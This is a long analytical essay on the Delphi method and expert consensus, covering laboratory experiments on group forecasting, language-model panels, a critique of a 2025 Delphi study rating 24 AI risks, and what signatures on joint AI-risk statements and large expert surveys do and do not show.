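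A tally of wins gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one and doesn't show how much more accurate the winner was. It also leaves out unpublished experiments. If the people in the simple average answered only once, Delphi's advantage includes whatever its panelists gained by thinking again. Most of these experiments also used a simplified laboratory version of Delphi. Rowe and Wright complain that experimenters often failed to control how much the panelists knew or what feedback they saw, so the results don't transfer easily to Delphi in general. They think a well-run Delphi study with real experts might do better than the laboratory ones, but the tally can't show whether that's true.

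Later, separate evidence is mildly favourable to Delphi. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, found Delphi more accurate than a simple average, while nominal groups (structured meetings in which people first write down their answers alone) and prediction markets were little better than one. Participants preferred talking in person, which might explain why meetings remain in use. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* studied work groups that made real sales forecasts and found that one of the two largest improvements came with Delphi's first round, rather than with the later rounds meant to refine it.

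Dalkey describes an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, some students using Delphi and others using any method they liked. Delphi was more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on two. Campbell then had the Delphi groups meet and agree on forecasts for some of the indices, and the discussion made seven of nine forecasts worse. Groups that had been talking freely all along improved in six of nine. The numbers are small, but a facilitator who ends a Delphi study with a meeting to settle the final wording might want to keep the last anonymous answers too.

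### Confidence can rise without accuracy

Boje and Murnighan tested 324 students on four problems and published the results in *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* (1982). In the Delphi groups, each student wrote an estimate with a supporting fact or reason, and the experimenters copied these word for word for the rest of the group to read. Other students reconsidered the problems alone, and everyone answered three times. Boje and Murnighan's working paper, *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (1978), gives the average estimates.

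| Problem | Correct answer | Delphi, first and third estimates | Alone, first and third estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men among 100 people who weigh 150 pounds | 81 | 74, then 79 | 73, then 73 |
| Men among 100 people who are 68 inches tall | 64 | 65, then 72 | 68, then 71 |
| Diameter of Jupiter in miles | 86,800 | 95,990, then 173,100 | 119,600, then 136,600 |
| Dollar bills in a pound | 490 | 653, then 816 | 942, then 1,018 |
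| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | | 3.5, then 4.2 | 3.1, then 3.5 |

The Delphi groups got worse on three of the four problems while growing more confident. Some students had tried to sway the others by mentioning an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank. Boje and Murnighan suspected groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree overrides its judgment. But the students who worked alone also became more confident, and their increase was more than half as large as the Delphi groups'. Since they faced no group pressure, merely answering the same question three times seems to make people more confident.

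The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Boje and Murnighan averaged the estimates instead of taking medians, so a few wild guesses about Jupiter could change the result a lot. Each condition also had at most seven groups, which Bolger and colleagues point out is too few to detect even large differences reliably. The experiment does show that a panel's rising confidence doesn't mean its accuracy is rising, a problem Tolon's false feedback also exposed.

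Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, asked whether Delphi improves forecasts or only gets the forecasters to agree. Their panelists forecast Australian rules football. Panelists were more likely to change their forecasts if they had low confidence or were in the minority. Giving way makes sense for unsure panelists if they are more often wrong, and for those in the minority only if the majority is usually right. Forecasts with better written reasons tended to be more accurate, so panelists could have learned from those reasons. But showing them reasons along with the group's statistics made little difference to the final forecasts, and the majority's opinion remained the strongest influence whether or not it was correct.

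Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, still recommend written reasons, as long as panelists have to evaluate every argument properly. They also warn that a confident colleague may be signalling status rather than knowledge. Because people tend to cling to their own opinions, a facilitator has to get them to revise their answers more than they want to, and give them a better reason to do so than the size of the majority.

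### When most people start out wrong

The effect of following the majority depends on the question. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) asked 52 students five questions, ten times each. The students could choose a right answer, a wrong one or "I am not sure", and after each round they saw how other participants had answered. A right answer earned ten tokens, "I am not sure" earned six and a wrong answer earned nothing, so it made sense to guess only when fairly confident.

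One question asked whether a picture of black and white dots contained more black or more white. The experimenters thought nobody could tell by looking, but announced that they had given one participant the answer. Another question was a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, on which most people make the same mistake.

| Question | Right at first | Wrong at first | Unsure at first | Right after ten rounds |
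|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white dots | 25% | 16% | 59% | 82% |
| Name of a film character | 37% | 8% | 55% | 78% |
| Machines making widgets | 41% | 35% | 24% | 60% |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | 41% | 27% | 32% | 59% |
| Logic puzzle with cards | 25% | 46% | 29% | 27% |

The dots and the cards started with the same share of right answers, but the group solved the dots and made almost no progress on the cards. This was because people without the right answer knew they were guessing about the dots but thought they had solved the cards. Girard and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb in which people who are right or wrong stay that way and the undecided join the larger camp. It predicts 84% right answers for the dots and 25% for the cards, both within two percentage points of the actual results, but it predicts too many right answers for the film and the Great Wall. The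 study had no group without feedback, so some of the change may have come from people reconsidering their answers on their own.

Koriat (2015) found the same pattern in groups that discussed their answers. On items that most people get wrong, discussion lowered accuracy further and raised confidence in the wrong answer.

A wrong majority doesn't always win. Girard and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Rahwan and others, which used the same widget question but asked for an exact number: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The popular wrong answer was at first several times more common than the right one, yet three of the four connected groups quickly converged on the right one. A person who sees someone else's answer of "five minutes" can check it in her head. The correct option in Girard's version,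 "less than 50 minutes", is harder to check. A lone expert with a correct but unpopular view therefore has a much better chance of persuading the others if they can verify it than if they see only her vote.

### Two crowds that gave opposite results

In 2011 Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing reported that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many independent guesses to average out near the truth. They asked factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in a given year, and let some people see the others' estimates before revising their own. The estimates grew closer together and people became more confident, but the group's estimate didn't improve. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the narrowed range, which made the range a worse guide to the truth for an outsider.

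Six years later, Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported nearly the reverse. They placed people in online networks and let them revise their estimates after seeing their neighbours'. When everyone had about equal influence, the estimates again grew closer together, but the average reliably became more accurate. In networks where everyone else saw only one central person's estimate, their estimates moved towards that person's, and the group's error became more likely to grow.

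Part of the conflict comes from what each team counted as harm. Lorenz and his co-authors focused on the loss of diversity, which happened in both experiments, while Becker and his co-authors looked mainly at the group's average. The covariance term is the likelier explanation for the rest. In Becker's experiment, people with more accurate first estimates revised less, so the average moved towards the truth, as it had at RAND. If accurate people in Lorenz's groups revised about as much as the others, the groups' estimates would have converged without improving. The influence of a central member can't explain the difference, because Lorenz's groups had no central member. His experiment was also small enough to miss a modest improvement. According to Girard and colleagues, critics disputed his interpretation, and a similar study with different statistical tests, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron's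 *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), found that more feedback led to better group decisions.

An ordinary Delphi study resembles Becker's equal networks because every answer counts equally towards the median. If the facilitator selects which reasons to pass on, the study is closer to the centralised network, because everyone reads one team's choice of arguments.

### Panels of language models

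Researchers can now run similar experiments on language models, which answer quickly and don't drop out. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging their unrevised forecasts with the human ones did better still. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Comparing revision with simple averaging is still the right test, because feedback can improve an individual's forecasts even when averaging would use the same information better.

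In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested several copies of a model that read one another's answers and reconsidered their own. Across seven sets of test questions, a majority vote on the first answers accounted for most of the gain that other researchers had credited to debate. They also proved that, in their mathematical model of debate, discussion by itself leaves the expected share of correct answers unchanged. This is because, much as in human panels, discussion moves the group toward the right answer about as often as away from it, unless right answers are more persuasive or harder to give up than wrong ones.

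These panels are useful for testing a procedure cheaply, but less useful as extra experts because copies of one model have the same training and tend to share its mistakes. Agreement among ten copies is therefore closer to one expert's opinion than to agreement among ten separate experts.

### Questions about AI that nobody can check yet

Some questions in AI safety, like those in these experiments, have answers that can be checked. If a panel forecasts whether any model will pass a certain score on a dangerous-skills test by next June, the facilitator can wait until June and see whether the first-round or last-round median was closer to the outcome. After a few dozen such questions, she'd know whether extra rounds help this panel. Checking takes little work and would be better evidence than any result from students answering almanac questions.

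Delphi is harder to assess on questions such as whether an AI system will escape human control within thirty years. A panel's record on one-year questions is some evidence, but its errors on longer-term questions may be different. An expert can be good at extrapolating test scores and still share her field's mistaken picture of what a much more capable system would do. The 12 wins to 2 don't show that Delphi would help here either, since its success rate depends on how many questions resemble the dots and how many resemble the cards. Experimenters chose the mix in their studies, and nobody knows the mix in AI safety. There is reason to worry, because researchers who have read the same few papers can easily be confident of the same wrong answer.

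First-round answers contain some clues to their accuracy. At RAND, individuals' ratings of their own competence didn't identify a more accurate subgroup, but the group's average rating and the spread of its answers together predicted how far off the median would be. When the average rating was at least 3 on a scale that usually ran to 5 and the answers were close together, the median was typically off by about 15%. When the ratings were as high but the answers were widely scattered, it was off by a factor of nearly five. A facilitator should therefore keep a record of the first-round spread, because the spread becomes less informative after feedback. These clues would fail on a question like the card puzzle, though, where a shared mistake produces both close agreement and high confidence.

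The experiments suggest using a second round to share evidence that panelists can check. Suppose most of a panel trusts a method for detecting deception in AI models because of one well-known paper, but one member has found a bug in the paper's code. If the panel sees only how many experts trust the method, she will look like an outlier, and anyone undecided will side with the majority. If the facilitator also circulates the bug and the corrected result, the others can run the code themselves.

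Questions of value are harder to test. Dalkey suggested that one could treat a value judgment as an estimate of some correct answer if individual judgments weren't arbitrary, similar groups reached similar results, and groups converged after feedback. Convergence is weak support, since panels also converge on figures that an experimenter has invented. He also mentioned some evidence that people hardly converge when reporting their personal feelings.

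An AI safety panel that ranks research priorities usually mixes factual estimates with value judgments. Two experts may disagree about funding a monitoring system because one thinks it would catch 90% of dangerous behaviour and the other thinks 20%. A good experiment could show which estimate is closer. They may also agree on 90% but disagree about how much of users' privacy is worth giving up for that. Another Delphi round could tell each expert what the other cares about, but no later measurement will show that the median of their answers on that question was accurate.

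## How much agreement did 272 AI experts reach in the 2025 Delphi study?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks, from biased loan decisions to AI-designed weapons. The headline result is that, on average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Individual answers varied enormously, so this result doesn't show that the experts agreed. They were far from agreeing about which risks matter most, though they came much closer to agreeing about who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them.

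### Who answered which questions

The team emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, and participants nominated colleagues. These two channels reached 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so participants came through a public self-nomination form and the team's professional networks, for which there is no response rate. All participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, and 228 of the 272 had both.

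Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 663 invited people who didn't complete the survey may have been less worried, or they may just have been busier. Only 9 of the 227 panel members who reported their type of employer worked for the companies that build the most advanced models.

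Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, between eight and nine each on average, so the ranking compares the views of 24 overlapping panels, none of which included all 272 experts. The difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions had 163 raters, environmental harm had 34, and the five risks rated most severe had between 68 and 120. Restricting the ratings this way kept people from guessing about subjects they had never studied. But it also meant that each risk was rated by people who had chosen to work on it, who have probably read many of the same papers and may take their subject more seriously than outsiders would.

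The study had three rounds:

1. In September 2025, the experts gave their ratings and could add written reasons.
2. In October, they saw histograms of the panel's ratings, other experts' comments without names, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. The form already contained their own earlier answers, which they could change or leave alone.
3. In November, they did the same again with the October results.

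In all, 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

### An average of very different forecasts

Each expert rated a risk's severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points on catastrophic meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues averaged these figures. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

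| Risk | Experts who claimed the field | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Approximate standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 29 points |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 29 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 20 points |
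| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 20 points |

The last column shows an approximate standard deviation, calculated by dividing the width of each published interval by 3.92 and multiplying by the square root of the number of raters. This works because an interval around an average is wider when people's answers differ more and narrower when more people answer.

For all five risks, the standard deviation is larger than the average, and this would still be true if only 79% of the raters counted. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, a spread this large means many experts were well below the average and a smaller number were far above it. If two-thirds of a panel said 5% and the other third said 55%, nobody's estimate would be near the average of about 22%. The standard deviation would be about 24 points, and both figures are close to those for dangerous capabilities.

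Saeri and colleagues openly report that experts "diverge sharply" over how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They publish the full distribution of points for the risks they rank, and they don't apply a consensus threshold to severity. Readers of the shorter versions can easily miss the disagreement. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, leads with the finding that experts judged 18 of 24 risks to carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the charts, says the bars for catastrophic harm show "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". Someone who takes that literally will wrongly conclude that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and the rest don't.

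The count of 18 is also uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, which Saeri and colleagues call a reference level for comparing risks, and small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across that level. The order of the top five means little because their average severities all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

### What counts as a catastrophe

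The top level of the severity scale covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, and harms such as the global collapse of democracy. If the first two were equally bad, the scale would value each life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, but they needed one scale for 24 different risks, and any such scale would require awkward comparisons.

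Experts interpreted "catastrophic" differently in their comments. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that goes well for society. A third had in mind an AI system that creates a virus in a laboratory and kills humanity.

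An expert who thinks scams have already passed the threshold could assign most of her probability to "catastrophic" without expecting anything to get worse. Two experts may therefore expect the same future but answer 60 points apart, or both answer 20% while forecasting different events. Some of the spread in the table is disagreement about the scale, and we can't tell how much without knowing which kind of harm each expert had in mind.

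It's also unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may have become associated with every risk without increasing it. A panel member had raised a similar problem, asking whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

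The experts rated the risk of mistreating AI systems that might have feelings, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the environment. Their comments showed that some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans, which the ratings alone would not have revealed. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of the main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

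The experts agreed far more about whether precautions would help. They rated severity again, this time assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, with effect sizes between 0.73 and 0.84. On this measure, about 0.87 would mean that every expert had lowered their rating. But the agreement follows almost directly from the wording, because sensible efforts against a risk should reduce it. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

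### The panel's priorities

One question asked every expert to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that they were most concerned about over the next five years. No risk appeared in more than 26.8% of the answers.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence at scale | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared view of reality | 21.6% |
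| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of the answers. The most common choice appeared about twice that often. Saeri and colleagues rightly describe the answers as dispersed, and this question is the most relevant one in the study for someone deciding what to fund first.

The list of risks makes the experts' views look somewhat more dispersed than they were. An expert worried about AI-designed bioweapons could choose weapons or dangerous capabilities, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge overlap. Between 27% and 48% of the experts chose at least one of the two, depending on how many chose both. With ten broader categories, experts with the same views would have appeared to agree more.

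The answers also don't closely match the severity ratings. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest people may have been reacting to vivid risks outside their own field, or to harms the severity scale doesn't capture.

According to the supplement, all 272 experts answered, but one of the five percentages is 21.6%, and no whole number of people out of 272 rounds to that. All five fit a group of 213, one fewer than the number who completed every round. The published priorities therefore probably leave out most of the people who dropped out.

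### Consensus at the ends of the scale

The panel agreed most clearly on who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. Experts rated seven kinds of actor on both questions for each risk, using a scale from 1 to 5. They rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

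The panel met the consensus threshold in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues call the threshold conservative and write that items meeting it "reflect genuine agreement rather than artefacts of aggregation".

The threshold does guard against one such artefact. If half the experts answer 1 and half answer 5, their average is 3, which looks moderate although nobody gave a moderate answer. The threshold would catch this, but it applies only to the final ratings, so it can't show whether the experts shared evidence or moved closer together after seeing one another's answers.

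It's also unclear which threshold for consensus the study used. Every version requires at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. The main text also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, while the supplement requires more than 50%, and the figure captions mention only the 90% rule. If 55 of 100 experts answer 5, 37 answer 4 and 8 answer something lower, that counts as consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

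The 50% requirement has no effect when the median is 5, the top of the scale, because no answer can be higher and so more than half must be 5. With a median of 3, fewer than half of the answers may be 3. If 30 experts answer 2, 40 answer 3 and 30 answer 4, every answer is within one point of the median, but the result fails the second test in both the main text and the supplement.

A scale also can't record differences beyond its last point, so the same spread of opinion can pass the rule at the end of the scale and fail it in the middle. For example, experts' underlying opinions might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, with each expert rounding to the nearest whole number and answering 5 if their opinion lies beyond it. If the typical opinion is 5, about 69% answer 5 and 93% answer 4 or 5, which passes every version of the rule. If the typical opinion is 3, about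 38% answer 3 and 87% answer within one point of it, which fails every version.

The next table shows the largest standard deviation of opinion that would still count as consensus in this simple model.

| Version of the rule | Typical opinion is 3 | Typical opinion is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within one point of the median | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| The same, and over 50% on the median | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| The same, and over 60% on the median | 0.59 | 1.17 |

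Under the main text's rule, ratings at the top of the scale can vary about twice as much as those in the middle and still count as a consensus. A median of 3 can also be a sign of disagreement, because answers spread across the whole scale usually have a median near the middle. Some of the gap between 81% and 14% would therefore appear even if the experts agreed equally well about everything. MIT's summary attributes the weaker agreement about moderately vulnerable industries to uncertainty over how they will adopt AI. That may be partly true, but the scale would produce a similar pattern without that uncertainty.

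For a median of 5 to pass, nine in ten experts had to choose 4 or 5 when they could have chosen any rating, so the panel does regard AI users as highly exposed to many of these risks. But the figures can't support a comparison between agreement at the top of the scale and agreement in the middle.

The ratings for companies that supply computing power and data are a better test of agreement. Their median vulnerability was 2 for most risks, and experts often reached a consensus. If Saeri and colleagues applied the main text's rule, more than 60% of experts chose exactly 2 in those cases, which the end of the scale can't explain. If they applied only the 90% rule, any mixture of "not at all", "minimally" and "moderately" vulnerable would have counted as a consensus.

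Experts can also give the same rating and mean different things by it, because the definition of responsibility combined who should act, who is able to act and who causes the harm. One expert rated governments as minimally responsible for AI-driven fraud because a judge isn't responsible for crimes, only for holding criminals to account. Someone who agreed with that reasoning could still have given governments a 5 for their duty to make rules. Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also distinguish disagreements about vulnerability, which better evidence could often settle, from disagreements about responsibility, which depend largely on values.

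### How the scale changes the amount of consensus

Many other Delphi studies have the same problem. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus by the percentage of people who agree. That percentage depends on how many points on the scale count as the same answer.

Schifano and Niederberger describe how Lange and colleagues (2020) compared scales of three, five and nine points, all with a 75% cut-off. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. De Meyer and colleagues also found more consensus with a longer scale. In both comparisons, the number of points that counted as agreement changed along with the length of the scale, so the results partly reflect how the researchers defined agreement, rather than longer scales making people more agreeable.

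Saeri and colleagues' 90% rule would favour shorter scales. When the median is in the middle, "within one point of the median" covers every answer on a three-point scale, so a panel with a median of 2 would reach a consensus whatever its members answered. If people chose at random, about 60% would fall within one point of the middle on a five-point scale and 33% on a nine-point scale.

The 90% requirement is well above the 60% that chance would produce, and higher than the 75% that many health researchers use. But a threshold's strictness also depends on how many points of the scale count toward it. A requirement of 75% on a single point of a five-point scale may be harder to meet than one of 90% across three points.

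### What happened between the rounds

The study had no group that answered three times without feedback, so it can't show how much the histograms and comments affected the final ratings. Neither the paper nor the public charts show how far answers moved between rounds. The team's data is public, so anyone could calculate this if the files keep each round's answers separate.

The comments show that some experts changed their minds for a reason. One raised the vulnerability of schools and universities from minimal to high after reading other comments, explaining that schools hold sensitive records and often lack the staff to respond when something goes wrong. Others held out, including an expert who thought every kind of actor was at least highly vulnerable to false information and wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". These examples are encouraging, but the team chose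 three to five comments per risk, partly for being concrete and clear, and an expert who moved to the median just to fit in probably wouldn't have written a comment that was selected.

The pre-filled answers probably worked against artificial convergence. Schifano and Niederberger report that in an experiment by Meijering and Tobi, experts changed their ratings less often when they could see their own previous answer. But an unchanged rating doesn't show whether the expert reconsidered it. For each risk, the survey asked for 14 ratings of actors and 14 of industries. Besides the severity questions, an expert with the average number of fields had well over 200 ratings to review, and many people would leave most of them unchanged.

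The AI-generated summaries may have had the opposite effect. The supplement reproduces one about AI systems that pursue their own goals, a field that 125 experts had claimed. The summary appears above a list of 12 comments and includes the judgment that "skepticism dominates" on the value of precautions. A panel member who read only the summary could easily mistake the leaning of a few commenters for the view of the panel. The full comments were also available, and at least one expert quoted a line from the summary and argued against it.

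### The experts who left

It is also unknown whether the 58 experts who didn't complete every round differed from those who did. Losing 21% of a panel over three long questionnaires is unremarkable, and it changed nothing if those who left had views like everyone else's. But a panel can reach consensus because dissenters leave, and when agreement is close to the 90% mark, a handful of departures would be enough.

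Dissenters could have raised the agreement by leaving only if the researchers discarded their answers. Saeri and colleagues don't say whether they kept the last answers of people who dropped out. They report 34 to 163 raters per risk, which matches the number of people among all 272 who claimed expertise in each field, so perhaps they did. In that case, dropouts couldn't have raised the agreement, but some of the "final" ratings would come from people who never saw any feedback.

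### Panel members as co-authors

The paper has 188 authors. Five formed the core team that designed and ran the study, and many of the other 183 were on the panel. If all 183 were, they made up two-thirds of it. The core team says that no author with competing interests took part in the design or analysis, and it collected the ratings anonymously, so co-authorship is unlikely to have distorted individual answers much. It may also have given panelists a reason to finish. But the 188 names shouldn't count as further support for the ratings, since most of them may belong to people who gave those ratings.

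Co-authorship matters more for the paper's conclusions than for its ratings. A panel member who became a co-author gave her ratings anonymously, then put her name to conclusions the panel had never voted on. Saeri and colleagues call for urgent action and suggest regulation, liability rules and mandatory insurance. MIT's public summary lists similar recommendations under the words "Experts point to three implications". The survey asked who is responsible for each risk, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask which measures would work or which anyone should adopt. The recommendations may well be sensible, but they are the authors' interpretation of the ratings.

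## What do signatures on a joint statement about AI risk show?

Many members of the 2025 Delphi panel rated risks anonymously and later put their names to a paper. A joint statement collects names but no anonymous ratings. A list of 300 names looks the same whether the organisers asked 330 people and 91% agreed to sign, or asked 3,000 and 10% agreed.

The number of signatures also depends on the wording. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 researchers think advanced AI could be very dangerous, 500 of those 800 also expect the danger within twenty years, and 200 of those 500 also want governments to halt the work now. If people sign whatever they fully agree with, a statement with all three claims gets 200 signatures, one with the first two gets 500, and one with only the first gets 800. The organisers can quadruple their support by deleting two claims, without changing anyone's mind. But the 800 signatures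 don't help an official decide whether to halt the work.

### The 90% rule at Asilomar

The Asilomar principles of 2017 came out of a more elaborate process than the later statements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the think tank's staff produced them in four steps, before and during a conference in California:

1. They reviewed reports on AI, listed the views they found on how to manage it, and boiled these down to a set of principles by looking for overlaps.
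2. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list substantially.
3. Small groups at the conference discussed the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version, and kept the principles that at least 90% supported.

Twenty-three principles passed. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious and that the organisers had meant 90% to be a high bar.

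Requiring 90% approval is a high bar for each principle, but it doesn't guarantee that many attendees accept the whole list. If a different tenth of the attendees rejects each principle, ten principles are enough for everyone to reject at least one. If every principle has exactly 90% support and people's objections are unrelated, only about 9% (0.9²³) accept all 23. The real share was probably much higher, because some principles will have had nearly everyone's support and the same few people may have objected to several.

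The rule also hid what the attendees disagreed about, because the organisers left any item with less than 90% support off the published list.

Some of the surviving principles are vague. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* points out that two of them call for AI to conform with human values, though people disagree about values. Another is that, because there is no consensus on how capable AI could become, we should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limit. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, agreed with this one because he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he thought worrying about that distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, took the same principle to mean that safety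 researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible.

### People who signed a letter they disagreed with

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The request was specific, but people may have signed without wanting a pause. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signers about this for *Why They're Worried*. They emailed 143 signers, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

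Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

Many signatories sympathised with a pause, even if they thought it unrealistic. Others wanted to give companies an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act, or get the public to pay attention. Their worries included false information, fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, who worried most about extinction, signed the same letter as Joe Kwon, whose research deals with more immediate problems.

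All the signers thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none wanted to leave it entirely to the free market. But this is a much weaker claim than the one they signed. The earlier example depended on people signing only what they fully agree with. These people signed because they expected the letter to do some good, so even a precisely worded statement doesn't guarantee that its signers hold a precise view.

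*Why They're Worried* is a course paper that was not peer-reviewed, and only about a quarter of the people its authors emailed contributed. Signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who fully agreed with the letter. The paper doesn't establish how many of the letter's signers, over 50,000 by the paper's count, had similar doubts. But it shows that some prominent ones signed without wanting or expecting what the letter asked for.

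### From one sentence to a ban

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists signers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

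The statement contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% can sign it, but so can someone who puts it at 1%, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million deaths on average. The signatures show that hundreds of prominent people, including some who build AI systems, will say in public that the risk deserves serious attention, but not how likely they think extinction is or what they would give up to prevent it.

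The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) asks for much more. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the first signers, as one would expect, since the statement goes beyond naming a risk and calls for a ban on something their companies might build.

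The 2025 superintelligence statement attracted far more names than the one-sentence 2023 statement. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 the same day. Anyone could sign online, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total at more than 50,000. In a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) pointed to a second site that also collected signatures and guessed that the second site checked names less strictly.

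The total grew about twentyfold on the first day because the link spread, so the growth doesn't show how many scientists favoured a ban. Comparing the total with the number who signed the 2023 sentence is equally uninformative, because the organisers drew on different groups of people. The range of signers is more informative. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed, so a politician can see that the idea has supporters in both American parties.

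The wording also makes the end of the ban depend on a consensus without specifying how to measure it. Signers could agree with every word and still disagree about whether 75% of experts would be enough, or who counts as an expert. At Asilomar, the same institute had set the threshold at 90% of the people at its own conference.

### What surveys of larger groups found

A one-time survey can include people who would never sign a joint statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied in October 2023. Three randomly chosen groups received different questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

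| What causes the disaster | Replies | Median | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

As in the 2025 Delphi study, the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so people disagreed widely. The average answer to the second question is also 3.2 points higher than the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. The difference is about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People may have given higher answers to the second question because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

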